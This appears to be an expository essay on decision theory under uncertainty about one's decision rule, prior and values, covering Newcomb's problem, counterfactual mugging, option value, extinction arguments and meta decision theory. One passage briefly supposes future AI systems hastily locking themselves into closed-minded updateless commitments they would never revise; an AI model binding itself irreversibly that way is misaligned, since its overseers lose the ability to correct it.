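# Whether an Agent Unsure of Its Decision Theory, Prior and Values Should Postpone Irreversible Choices

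## The three things an agent may be unsure of, and what makes a choice irreversible

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will result. An agent is anything that chooses among acts to achieve its ends, such as a person or a committee. Most of the field deals with uncertainty about facts, such as whether a drug will work. But an agent can also be unsure of the standards by which it decides. It may doubt the rule it uses to rank its acts (its decision theory), the probabilities it started from before seeing the evidence (its prior), or the numbers that express how good each outcome is by its own values (its utility function). Philosophers and economists disagree about whether an agent with such doubts should postpone choices it cannot undo.

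An invented case shows how much can depend on these standards. The director of a charitable foundation must sign away its whole endowment by midnight, and nobody can revoke the deed. She can fund clinics that will save 5,000 lives in her own country, or contribute to a vaccine against a disease that may never arrive. If the disease does arrive, it will strike her country and a neighbouring one, and her money will save 8,000 lives in each. The director of a sister foundation in the neighbouring country faces the same choice tonight, and his money would add as much to the vaccine as hers. The two cannot speak to each other, but they trained together and have so far reasoned alike on everything.

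Suppose she puts the chance of the disease at one half and counts only lives at home. Her gift would then save 4,000 of them on average if it went to the vaccine and 5,000 if it went to the clinics, and this difference is the same whatever her colleague does. But her colleague will almost certainly choose as she does. If both pay for the vaccine, she can expect 8,000 lives saved at home, and if both pay for clinics, 5,000. Her decision therefore depends on whether his likely choice should count in favour of her own act, which is a question of decision theory.

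Her choice also depends on the other two standards. Nobody has ever seen an outbreak of this disease, so her figure of one half is mostly a starting point. If she started from 80 per cent, her gift alone would save 6,400 lives at home on average, and the vaccine would be the better choice whether or not she counted her colleague's gift. If she started from 10 per cent, both gifts together would save 1,600, and the clinics would be better either way. She must also decide how much a foreign life counts, which no news about the disease would tell her. If she counts foreign lives equally with lives at home and keeps the chance at one half, her own gift to the vaccine saves 8,000 people on average across the two countries, and she should choose it even if she ignores her colleague.

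### Decision theories

The standard rule for choosing under uncertainty is to maximise expected utility. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, writes it as

EU(Aᵢ) = Σⱼ p(Sⱼ) · u(Oᵢⱼ)

where Aᵢ is an act, the Sⱼ are the states the world might be in, p gives their probabilities, and u is the utility of the outcome of that act in that state. In her example a person wonders whether to live on a boat for a year. If the boat is seaworthy the year has a utility of 200, and if not, 20; the chances are even, so the expected utility is 110. Staying at home is worth 100 either way, so she should sail.

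The formula needs care when the probability of a state depends on the act. A student in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he may as well not study. He overlooks that studying raises his chance of passing. He needs the probability of passing *if he studies*, and decision theorists disagree about what that "if" means.

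Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb, illustrates the disagreement. An agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take the opaque box alone or both. A predictor has already forecast the choice. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. The agent knows all this. Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever choice people make.

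| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose performance is the best news about the outcome. It uses the ordinary conditional probability of each state, given that one performs the act. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 plus 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. With these payoffs, one-boxing has the higher expected value whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

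Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act expected to cause the best outcome. The money is already in the box or it isn't, and nothing the agent does now will change that. If q is the probability that the box is full, one-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever the value of q. The "if" here concerns what would happen, so the relevant probability is that the box would be full if the agent were to take both. Robert Stalnaker suggested this reading in a letter to David Lewis in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper worked it out in print in 1978. They distinguished an act's value as news from how effectively it brings about what the agent wants.

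One-boxers point out that they end up rich and two-boxers do not. Causal decision theorists answer that the set-up rewards irrationality, and that every one-boxer gave up $1,000. Neither side has found an argument that persuades the other. Dismissing the problem as fantasy doesn't help, because its essential feature is only that an inferior act is correlated with a good state without causing it. Gibbard and Harper noticed, as did Lewis, that a Prisoner's Dilemma between two people who think alike has this feature. The case of the two foundation directors has it too.

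A causal decision theorist can accept that someone who expects to meet such a predictor would do well to cultivate a disposition to take one box, because the disposition comes before the prediction and affects it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a possible reconciliation in which it is rational to acquire the disposition but still irrational to take one box. This is odd but consistent, and it means that an agent might have good reason to change how it decides before the choice arrives.

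*The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues) observes that CDT has more adherents among philosophers but that a number of intelligent and well-informed people hold EDT. It concludes that nobody should be close to certain of CDT. Disagreement among experts makes it hard to defend giving the minority view zero credence (degree of belief), though it doesn't determine how much credence that view deserves. Giving some credence to more than one decision theory is called decision-theoretic uncertainty.

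There are other candidates besides CDT and EDT. In Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, Omega, a perfectly honest being and an excellent predictor, has tossed a fair coin that came up tails, and now asks the agent for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The deal will not be repeated.

Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 minus 0.5 × $100, or $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the coin lands tails, paying just costs $100. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, both CDT and EDT lead the agent to refuse. The agent knows the coin fell tails, so paying neither causes a gain nor is evidence of one. An updateless agent pays because it follows the policy that looked best before its evidence came in, even when the evidence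 now favours another act.

In the discussion of Nesov's post, one defence of paying was that a person who wants to be the sort who pays when asked should pay when asked. The objection is that the agent is deliberately ignoring something it knows. One reader strengthened this objection by imagining a second being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have *refused* Omega. Let p be the agent's initial probability of meeting No-mega instead of Omega. With Nesov's amounts, a policy of paying is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better only if p is below about one third. The updateless agent therefore has to know what probabilities it held, or ought to have held, before it learned anything about which being it would meet.

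### Priors

Those starting probabilities are the agent's prior. A prior is relative to a body of evidence, since it is the set of credences, or degrees of belief, that an agent has before that evidence arrives. Bayesian epistemology, the theory of how credences should behave, has two main norms. The first is that credences must obey the probability calculus. The second, called conditionalisation, is that an agent who learns something must drop every possibility the evidence rules out and scale up the probabilities of the rest in proportion.

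These norms constrain an agent's beliefs surprisingly little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of field researchers who have seen a hundred ravens, all black, and wonder whether the next will be black too. Whether the hundred sightings should make them more confident depends on how they spread their credence at the outset. For example, Ann and Bob might both begin 50 per cent confident that the next raven will be black, and both give a 10 per cent chance to a run of a hundred black ravens. Ann divides that 10 per cent so that nine points go to "and the next is black too" and one to "and the next is not". Bob does the reverse. After the hundred ravens, Ann is 90 per cent confident that the next will be black, and Bob is 10 per cent confident. Most people will feel that Bob has gone wrong somewhere, but both he and Ann have obeyed the probability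 calculus and conditionalised correctly.

Bayesians disagree about what to require of a prior besides coherence. Subjective Bayesians permit any coherent prior, including Bob's. Objective Bayesians also require priors to be free from bias, usually by applying some form of the principle of indifference, under which an agent spreads its credence evenly over possibilities unless it has a reason not to. This principle has long been controversial. *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* (2025) proposes assessing credences by whether they would converge on the truth as inquiry continues, with convergence as a basic norm in its own right.

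Differences in priors are less worrying in the long run, but an agent with one permanent choice to make by midnight cannot wait that long. *Essays on Learning and Induction* explains a well-known theorem: two Bayesian agents whose priors give probability zero to the same events will each be certain that their opinions will merge as shared information accumulates. This explains why scientists with different hunches often end up agreeing. The foundation's director, however, has no run of past outbreaks to learn from. The agent facing Omega is worse off still, because the relevant prior covers beings it might have met but did not.

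The theorem also does not help when a possibility is missing from the prior. Macé, Clifton and Kollin's *Open-minded updatelessness* distinguishes being unsure whether a hypothesis is true from never having conceived of it, and uses the term "awareness growth" for discovering such a possibility, as when a player learns midway through a board game of a rule he had not thought of. Conditionalisation cannot handle awareness growth because the agent had no credence in the new possibility to scale up. The agent has to set a new prior over a wider set of hypotheses.

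### Values

The utility function is the part of the formula that decision theorists usually take as given. Thoma explains that expected utility theory constrains how an agent's preferences fit together, but not which ends the agent should have. The theory therefore can't help an agent resolve uncertainty about its ends.

LSE's *What ought to be our response to moral uncertainty* (2023) compares two gaps. An agent may lack the evidence to give outcomes precise probabilities, or the experience to give them a determinate value. The two seem similar, yet decision theories often treat them differently. They differ in that learning the facts may not resolve doubt about values. If the director knew everything about the disease, including who will catch it and when, she would still be just as unsure how much foreign lives count.

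Not every doubt about values is that hard to resolve. According to *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that a person who has never tasted Vegemite, a yeast spread, can't know the utility she would assign to eating it, because she doesn't know what it is like. She can easily find out by having some on toast. But she can't try having a child and then undo it. *Transformative experiences* (2015) quotes Paul's description of having a baby as a "major, irreversible, long-term and life-changing decision".

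Parenthood raises a further difficulty, discussed in an article on OUPblog, Oxford University Press's blog. Becoming a parent may increase the value a person places on being one. Should she decide by her current values, the values she will have afterwards, or some compromise? Her choice helps determine which utility function she will have, so her problem is no longer ignorance of a fixed one.

An agent may also be unsure about moral principles. Some people think there is a duty not to create bad lives but no duty to create good ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* includes this asymmetry among its puzzles. A person can know every relevant fact about a future life and still not know whether she accepts the asymmetry.

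One might try to treat all such doubts as doubts about fact. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a possible world as how good the agent would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection. What the agent would conclude is then a sort of fact, and the agent can assign credences to it. This probably helps with the Vegemite example. For moral principle, it mostly shifts the difficulty to specifying the ideal process of reflection, which two thoughtful people may do differently for reasons that depend on their values.

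### What makes a choice irreversible

A choice is irreversible when it removes options that the agent cannot recover without an unacceptable sacrifice. Irreversibility is a matter of degree, because a choice may remove one minor option or nearly all of them, and recovering an option may take a small fee, ten years' work, or more than anyone could give. A man who sells his house can perhaps buy it back at a loss. If the new owner has knocked it down, he can rebuild something like it, and whether that counts as recovery depends on what he valued about the house. So an agent that doubts its standards may also be unsure which choices are irreversible. If it doesn't know what an option is worth, it doesn't know what sacrifice would be acceptable to recover it, and if it doubts its prior, it may also doubt its estimate of the chance that recovery would succeed.

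Choices can be hard to undo for different reasons. A physical act can be hard to undo because of what it has changed: the money is gone, or the species is extinct. A binding promise is hard to break because of the penalty, and the size of the penalty limits how strongly it binds. Nesov describes the promise an agent could have made if it had heard of Omega's game before the coin toss. It signs a contract with a third party under which it forfeits $1,000 if it refuses to hand over the $100. Once the coin has fallen tails, paying costs $100 and refusing costs $1,000, so even an agent with no updateless inclinations pays. But the contract gives it no reason to pay more than $1,000. If Omega had asked for $1,500, the same agent would have broken its promise and saved $500.

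Some physical acts work as promises. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out his steering wheel makes the strongest possible promise not to swerve, and he gains by doing so before the other driver does. A commitment race occurs when each party gains by binding itself first, and so binds itself too soon.

An agent can also change its own way of deciding. The causal decision theorist who trains herself into one-boxing does this in a mild form. Macé and colleagues describe a more drastic form, in which an agent commits to an updateless plan and sticks to it whatever new possibilities it later thinks of. They call this closed-minded updatelessness and worry that future AI systems might hastily adopt something like it. Such changes are hard to undo because the agent will judge its new standards by those same standards.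 Unlike a person who regrets a contract, it may see nothing to regret, and so might never change back, even if it physically could. Parenthood, if it works as the OUPblog article suggests, is a familiar and mostly benign example.

### What waiting can mean

"Wait" can mean doing nothing, taking only reversible steps, or working on the philosophy, and advice to wait is ambiguous until one knows which.

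Doing nothing can be as irreversible as acting. Suppose the foundation's director takes no action before midnight. The endowment is still in the bank, but if the vaccine's makers needed the money by then, she has permanently lost the chance to fund them. Taking only reversible steps is different from doing nothing, and often takes more work. She might pay for a month of clinics out of income, or offer the vaccine's makers a pledge that she is free to withdraw. These steps preserve what economists call option value, the extra worth of keeping a choice open because one may learn something before making it.

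Neither plan teaches her anything about her standards. She may learn more about the disease while she waits, but waiting won't tell her how to answer Newcomb's problem or what she owes to foreigners. To make progress on those questions, she has to work on the philosophy or pay someone else to, and she can do that whether she keeps her options open or signs irrevocable deeds. The timing of the work can also matter. An agent that first thinks about updatelessness after Omega's coin has landed has missed the time when a policy of paying was worth $4,950 by anyone's standards.

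Five positions on what such an agent should do recur in the literature. It can wait, avoiding irreversible steps while it works on its standards, because what it learns may change the choice. It can weigh the theories and act now, as MacAskill and colleagues do for CDT and EDT, giving each theory a weight that increases with the agent's credence in it and with the stakes under that theory. The best-known form of this approach is meta decision theory. It can commit early, before other agents commit and it has to adapt to them. It can commit revisably, which for Macé and colleagues means following the policy it should have adopted at the start, judged by the wider set of hypotheses it has now. Or it can leave the philosophy to wiser successors, as Arbital's essay proposes leaving decision theory to AI systems, and concentrate on handing the question over well.

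## The case for postponing irreversible choices

Economists worked out the case for waiting in the 1970s, when they were studying whether to build on wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974) concluded in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* that even an analyst who accounts for uncertainty by averaging over possible futures will favour building too often if building is permanent and people will later know more about what the land is worth. Claude Henry published the same result that year and named it the irreversibility effect.

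### Why comparing averages favours the permanent act

Suppose a government can flood a valley now to make a reservoir, or leave it wild for ten years and then decide. Over those ten years, the reservoir would bring in $3 million and the wild valley $1 million. After that, the reservoir would be worth $10 million. The wild valley would be worth $16 million if a plant that grows only there yields a useful drug and nothing if it doesn't, and the two outcomes are equally likely.

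Leaving the valley wild for now is better than flooding it, because in ten years the government will know whether the drug works. If it does, the government will keep the valley and get 16. If it doesn't, the government will flood the valley and get 10. The average of the two is 13, and the wild valley is worth 1 in the meantime, so waiting is worth 14. Flooding now is worth 13 (3 + 10). An analyst who uses only the average later value of the wild valley, 8, will miss the benefit of waiting. Because 8 is less than the reservoir's 10, the analyst will conclude that the government should flood the valley at some point, and that flooding it now is better than flooding it in ten years (1 + 10 = 11).

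The analyst went wrong by fixing the later choice in advance. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the 1974 model and defines option value as the difference this makes:

OV = E[max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)}] − max{E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)]}

Here B(0, θ) is the later benefit of preserving the land, B(1, θ) is the later benefit of developing it, θ is whatever nobody knows today, and E is the expected value. The first term assumes the government chooses after learning θ, and the second assumes it chooses before. For the valley, the option value is 13 − 10 = 3. Fisher proves that the option value is never negative, because a government that has learned θ can still make the choice it would have made without that knowledge, and will choose differently only when that is better. I. J. Good's theorem about free evidence uses the same reasoning.

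This argument does not depend on risk aversion, since the figures can be sums of money. Arrow and Fisher called their concept quasi-option value to distinguish it from an older one, also called option value, which came from risk aversion and could be positive or negative.

Option value is not always large enough to justify waiting. If the reservoir would bring in 5 over the first ten years instead of 3, flooding now would be worth 15 and waiting would still be worth 14. To justify acting now, the permanent act's average value must exceed the alternative's by a margin, which is 3 in this case.

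Fisher also shows that the model is equivalent to a model of business investment by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. A firm can sink money into a widget factory today, or wait to see whether the price of widgets rises or falls. Its freedom to wait resembles a financial option, which gives the holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a set price. This freedom is valuable only if the firm will learn something in the meantime and can still change its plans in response. For the same reason, the OECD, in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, requires a chance to learn as well as uncertainty and irreversibility.

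The 1974 results concern all-or-nothing choices, or benefits that grow in proportion to the area developed. They apply less simply when a government can flood any part of a valley. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of his own conclusions about option value need modifying in that case. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails for people who are very unwilling to accept less in one period for more in another. In *Experimental evidence on the irreversebility effect*, laboratory subjects responded to the prospect of more information by keeping more flexibility, which seems to be much as Henry's result predicts.

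### From facts to philosophy

All of this concerns uncertainty about facts. Economists came closer to uncertainty about values when they considered changing tastes. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992), for example, derives option value from uncertainty about future preferences. But what people will want in fifty years is still a fact, which people alive then can find out.

MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, argues that the reasoning also applies to doubts about moral principle. He uses "moral information" for anything that should change a person's confidence in a moral claim, whether an argument, an intuition or an experience. A newspaper seller may find it worth paying to learn about demand because the answer may change how many papers he buys. A person may likewise find it worth paying for moral information because it may change what she does.

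Suppose an irreversible act is worth +10 if theory X is right and −10 if rival theory Y is right. The agent's credence is 60 per cent in X and 40 per cent in Y, and refraining is worth 0 on either theory. Acting now has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2. The agent could instead wait and study, which would subtract 1 from the value of the outcome. Let q be the probability that study settles which theory is right.

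If study does settle the question, the agent will act if X is right and refrain if Y is right, which is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6. If study settles nothing, the agent is back where it began and acts for an expected 2. Waiting is therefore worth

6q + 2(1 − q) − 1 = 1 + 4q

which is more than 2 whenever q is above 25 per cent.

The 4 in this formula is the 40 per cent chance that Y is right, multiplied by the loss of 10 that the agent would then avoid. Study brings no other benefit here, because the agent already meant to act and good news about X changes nothing. More generally, an agent that would otherwise act should wait if

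q × (1 − p) × L > c

where p is its credence in X, L is the loss if Y is right, and c is the cost of waiting. If the stakes rise to plus or minus 100 and waiting still costs 1, the threshold for q falls from 25 per cent to 2.5 per cent. If instead the agent's credence in X rises to 90 per cent, with the original stakes, even study that was certain to settle the question would only break even. An agent more confident than that should act at once. So the argument supports waiting when the stakes are large and the agent is far from sure, and gives no reason to put off every permanent choice until philosophers have finished.

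Study rarely settles a philosophical question, but it can still justify waiting if it has a good enough chance of bringing the agent's credence in X below 50 per cent, where the agent would no longer act. Suppose the agent expects to end up either 90 per cent confident in X or 15 per cent confident, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so that its expected credence is still 60 per cent, as it should be. At 90 per cent it will act, for an expected 8, and at 15 per cent it will refrain, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 8 − 1, or 3.8, compared with 2 for acting now. Weaker study might leave it at 70 or 45 per cent, with the same probabilities. Waiting would then be worth only 0.6 × 4 − 1, or 1.4, and the agent should act now.

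In these sums, 10 units on theory X are the same size as 10 units on theory Y, but not everyone accepts that rival theories share a scale.

### What the argument takes for granted

Waiting pays only if study informs the agent, the option is still open afterwards, and the agent acts on what it has found.

In Arrow and Fisher's model, people learn more about the land as time passes, whether or not anyone develops it. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this independent learning. Philosophical questions aren't answered just by the passage of time, and some things may be learned only by acting. L. A. Paul suggests that a person can discover what parenthood is worth to her only by becoming a parent. If so, waiting will teach her little about its worth.

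MacAskill thinks the argument needs very little moral realism, and this is his reply to a sceptic who says that ethics contains nothing to discover. It is enough that moral claims can be true or false in some sense and that people can have better or worse evidence about them. Even someone who thinks morality is a matter of what she would want if she were fully rational can be mistaken about what that is. In MacAskill's view, she should expect to learn more from study than a firm realist would, because she is only trying to find out what she values. She could estimate her chance of changing her mind from how often she has done so in past months of study.

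The option also has to survive the delay, since an answer is no use to an agent that can no longer act on it.

Finally, the agent has to be willing to use the answer. MacAskill imagines a newspaper seller so stubborn and lazy that he will buy no papers however strong the demand, which makes news about demand worthless to him. Likewise, if the agent in the worked example would go ahead even after learning that Y is right, it loses 1 by studying and gains nothing. Suppose it has a 50 per cent chance of settling the question and a 40 per cent chance of heeding an unwelcome answer. Study then has a 20 per cent chance of preventing a mistake, if there is one to prevent. That is below the 25 per cent threshold, so the agent should act now. Willingness is harder to take for granted when waiting means leaving the choice to people not yet born than when the agent that studies will also choose.

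### Extinction

MacAskill's main example is someone who thinks human extinction would be good. As long as there are people, some will suffer and some will fight wars, and several philosophers hold that preventing bad things matters more than promoting good ones. Someone who gives enough extra weight to the bad, or who expects humanity to manage its future poorly, might reach this conclusion. MacAskill argues that even this person should want to prevent extinction in the near term and leave the choice to later generations.

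He argues first that the stakes are large. If humanity lasts as long as the median mammal species, it has another two million years, which at ten billion lives per century means 2 × 10¹⁴ future people. Extinction is also permanent, whereas if people survive they can still let humanity die out later or reduce its numbers. And he expects people to keep making moral progress over the next few centuries, as they have in the past, and so to have better evidence by then about whether extinction would be good.

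He illustrates this with a simple model. Suppose we have a credence of 0.8 that creating new people is bad and 0.2 that it is good, and each life counts for one unit either way. Extinction now would prevent 2 × 10¹⁴ lives, so its expected value is (0.8 − 0.2) × 2 × 10¹⁴, or 1.2 × 10¹⁴. Suppose also that 300 years of research would settle the question. If new people turn out to be bad (an 80 per cent chance), the delay will have added 3 × 10¹⁰ of them, for an expected loss of 2.4 × 10¹⁰. If they turn out to be good (a 20 per cent chance), the delay will have saved 2 × 10¹⁴ good lives, for an expected gain of 4 × 10¹³, which is more than 1,600 times the expected loss.

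In MacAskill's model, delaying for research would be worthwhile even if the research had only about one chance in 2,000 of settling the question, provided that humanity could and would still die out if it learned nothing. He estimates that the people of the next few centuries make up about 0.02 per cent of the lives at stake, while the chance of our changing our moral view in that time is perhaps 1 per cent or more.

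That proviso is the weak point. In 2013 the philosopher Nick Bostrom had also argued from option value, saying that because we are deeply unsure of our ultimate aims, we should preserve our ability to recognise value and steer towards it. Rozendal (2019) challenges both arguments in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long-Term Future*, in a passage available separately as *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*. Rozendal argues that survival creates option value only if later people are both able and motivated to change humanity's course. But people wise, powerful and coordinated enough to end humanity for moral reasons would probably have made the future good already. Rozendal expects most bad futures to come from a humanity that is powerful but unwise or divided, and such a humanity would not use the option.

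One change to MacAskill's model shows how much depends on this. Let r be the probability that later people both learn the truth and act on it, and suppose that otherwise humanity carries on regardless. Leaving aside the small cost of the delay, survival is then worth

r × 4 × 10¹³ − (1 − r) × 1.2 × 10¹⁴

which is positive only if r is above 75 per cent. One chance in 2,000 was enough as long as humanity could be relied on to stop. Without that assumption, a person with these credences needs three chances in four.

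In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz apply the argument to settling space, where they expect most future people to live. Later people could decide better than we can if they had better values, understood better what settling space would be like, or were more willing and able to act on moral reasons. But to refrain from settling space, they would have to do well on all three, and they might have to resist strong economic incentives and stop every group from setting out. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think people would manage this in a fair share of possible futures, but they expect most of the harm in futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would decide worse than we would. When they modelled this with a 90 per cent confidence interval of −0.9 to 0.9 for the value of the future, in arbitrary units, the option value was 0.07.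 They still favour reducing the risk of extinction, mostly on other grounds.

*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* collects several versions of this criticism. Lukas Gloor, who writes about priorities for people chiefly concerned with preventing suffering, observes that careful altruists would take that concern seriously, but that it is least needed in a future they control. He accepts that option value still makes preventing extinction somewhat more important, partly because some danger would remain even after a long reflection, in which humanity works out its values before shaping the far future. Anthony DiGiovanni adds that if settlers leave for distant stars before people have reflected together, the distances alone could prevent them from coordinating afterwards.

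The criticism is most convincing if the future would be bad because of cruelty or neglect, which wise descendants would avoid without having to end anything. It is less convincing for the person in MacAskill's model, who suspects that creating people is bad in itself. Even kind and well-organised descendants would have to discover that this was true and stop having children, so the option would still matter. In the discussion of the collected criticisms, one reader observed that the argument works best when people keep their own options open, because humanity is a different agent and may not choose as they would. The reader added that even people who keep their own options open might lose their ideals in the meantime.

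### Wei Dai's philosophy-first view

Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, draws a broader conclusion from such doubts. In a discussion of how an advanced AI system should get its decision theory, he suggested that it would be dangerous, or at least regrettable, to put a superhuman amount of computation into anything except philosophy.

Dai's reason is that any decision theory people come up with may be flawed. Other agents might exploit the flaw, or it might lead the agent to cooperate or negotiate badly, perhaps because the agent makes the necessary commitments too slowly or without enough cunning. Following the theory does nothing to repair the flaw, so Dai would rather use the computing power to find and fix such flaws, at least until that philosophical work leads to the conclusion that it is time to do something else.

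Dai's advice goes well beyond the worked example, where the agent stops studying as soon as the odds and the harm from delay favour action. The same formula would support the advice if the possible loss were vast and delay did little harm, but not if delay also did great harm, for instance because other agents were using the time to act.

Dai doesn't think philosophising is safe in itself, and he considers it a serious risk that an AI system might do it badly. For example, an agent that spends too long simulating another agent before they bargain weakens its own position, because the other agent then has an incentive to commit to accepting only a deal in its own favour.

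In a separate exchange, Dai gave similar advice to people. He thinks the strongest conclusion of careful philosophy so far is that we are still very far from knowing what rationality and morality consist of. The most important thing for now, in his view, is therefore to "accumulate and preserve normative option value", meaning the ability to do the best thing eventually, with the most resources. Below this he posted a longer version of his argument, which the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro had written after some discussion with him. That version presents "preserve normative option value" as a principle and the reduction of existential risks, which threaten to ruin humanity's prospects permanently, as its most urgent application.

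A critic in the same exchange replied that, apart from existential risk, this advice resembles what classical liberals already recommend: resist expansionist powers, uphold democracy and free speech, and let the economy grow. The critic thought philosophy was one of the riskier of the many routes to these rules, because intellectuals have been especially prone to commit too early to detailed systems such as communism. Dai answered that most of what people have called philosophy was not careful reasoning. But he conceded that some philosophical thinking may leave people worse off than none, and said he doesn't try to push random people into it.

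His concession affects the worked example, in which study may fail to give an answer but never gives a wrong one. Suppose instead that study always gives an answer, but the answer is wrong 30 per cent of the time, whichever theory is right. Waiting would then be worth 2, the same as acting at once.

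## The case for weighing the theories and acting now

The foundation's director has to sign by midnight, so she can't wait for philosophers to choose between CDT and EDT. But she may not need them to. Suppose she keeps the chance of the disease at one half and counts only lives at home. According to EDT, the vaccine is better by 3,000 lives, because her colleague will choose as she does. According to CDT, the clinics are better by 1,000. If her credence in EDT is p, the vaccine comes out ahead when

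p × 3,000 > (1 − p) × 1,000

which is when p is above 25 per cent. She could be 70 per cent confident in CDT and still have good reason to pay for the vaccine. Philosophers call this hedging: an agent goes along with a theory it thinks is probably wrong, because much more is at stake if that theory is right.

### Nozick's weights and MacAskill's credences

Robert Nozick raised the idea in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), after noticing that people's judgements about Newcomb's problem change with the amounts in the boxes. MacAskill turned Nozick's examples into two more precise cases in which the predictor is never wrong. In High-Stakes Predictor I, the transparent box contains a stick of gum. The opaque box contains the means to save a million children if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. In High-Stakes Predictor II, the transparent box contains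 the means to save a million children. The opaque box contains the means to save another million, plus the gum, if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty.

| | EDT favours one box by | CDT favours two boxes by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-Stakes Predictor I | a million lives, less a stick of gum | a stick of gum |
| High-Stakes Predictor II | a stick of gum | a million lives |

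EDT recommends taking one box in both cases, and CDT recommends taking two. MacAskill thinks each theory is clearly wrong in one case, because the agent should take only one box in the first, leaving the gum, and both boxes in the second.

Nozick proposed scoring each act by a weighted sum of its values under EDT and CDT. He considered treating the weights as degrees of confidence in the two theories but decided against it. He thought both principles are legitimate and that the weights measure how much force each has.

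MacAskill prefers the interpretation that Nozick rejected. In his meta decision theory, the agent should choose the act A with the highest meta expected value:

MEV(A) = Σᵢ C(Dᵢ) · Vᵢ(A)

Here the Dᵢ are the decision theories the agent takes seriously, C(Dᵢ) is its credence in each, and Vᵢ(A) is the value of act A according to Dᵢ. This is the ordinary expected utility formula with decision theories in place of states of the world. MacAskill complains that Nozick never explains where his weights come from or why the two kinds of value should be added together. Treating the weights as credences answers both questions.

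The two views also describe the agent's situation differently. Suppose the agent faces both high-stakes cases at once, with four boxes. The sensible choice is to leave the gum in the first pair and take both boxes in the second. According to both EDT and CDT this is a mistake, since each ranks some other choice higher by one stick of gum. But every other choice loses about a million lives according to at least one of them. A doctor who can't tell which of two diseases a patient has is in a similar position. She will prescribe a drug that nearly cures both over drugs that cure one and kill in the other, even though she knows it isn't the best drug for the patient. On Nozick's view the sensible choice is the right one, and there is no sense in which the agent ought to do anything else. MacAskill thinks this leaves out that the agent is knowingly settling for second best.

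### Should an agent hedge at all?

MacAskill and colleagues use two cases to answer the objection that an agent ought to do whatever the correct decision theory recommends, regardless of its doubts. In each case, the agent has nothing to lose according to one of the theories. Both involve a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time and an opaque box that contains $1 million if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box.

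In Almost Equal Amounts, the other box is certain to contain $980,000. The evidential expected value is $990,000 whether the agent takes one box or two, so EDT ranks the choices equally. CDT favours taking both by $980,000, so even an agent with 90 per cent credence in EDT should take both. In Empty Box, the other box is certain to be empty. CDT ranks the choices equally, while EDT favours taking one box by $980,000, so even an agent with 90 per cent credence in CDT should take one.

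Most people will probably agree with both verdicts, but no single theory gives both. If EDT is correct, it doesn't matter what the agent does in Almost Equal Amounts, and if CDT is correct, it doesn't matter what the agent does in Empty Box. So there seems to be some sense of "ought" that depends on an agent's credences in decision theories. MacAskill and colleagues also argue for this by noting that it would make sense to pay a few dollars for a book that reveals the right theory.

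These cases don't establish that an agent should hedge when something is at stake on both theories, because an agent could handle them by using its second-favourite theory only to break ties. The argument for hedging more widely rests mostly on judgements about the high-stakes cases. MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, argues that hedging also makes sense of two well-known puzzles that seem to refute EDT and CDT respectively.

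In the Smoking Lesion, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Susan would enjoy smoking. Most people think she should smoke, although EDT advises against it because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. In the Psychopath Button, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He is almost certain that he isn't one, but also quite confident that only a psychopath would press it. Most people think he shouldn't press the button, although CDT advises him to.

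In his thesis, MacAskill estimates that the stakes are higher for EDT than for CDT by about 10 to 1 in the Smoking Lesion, 99 to 1 in the standard Newcomb problem, and more than 99 to 1 in the Psychopath Button. The higher the ratio, the more the case seems to favour EDT. He also reverses his judgement about the Smoking Lesion by changing the stakes. In his variant, the lesion makes people smoke before they turn 35 and then burst into flames on their 35th birthday. Susan turns 35 tomorrow and has only a passing wish for a cigarette. MacAskill thinks she should not smoke, even though smoking still causes no harm.

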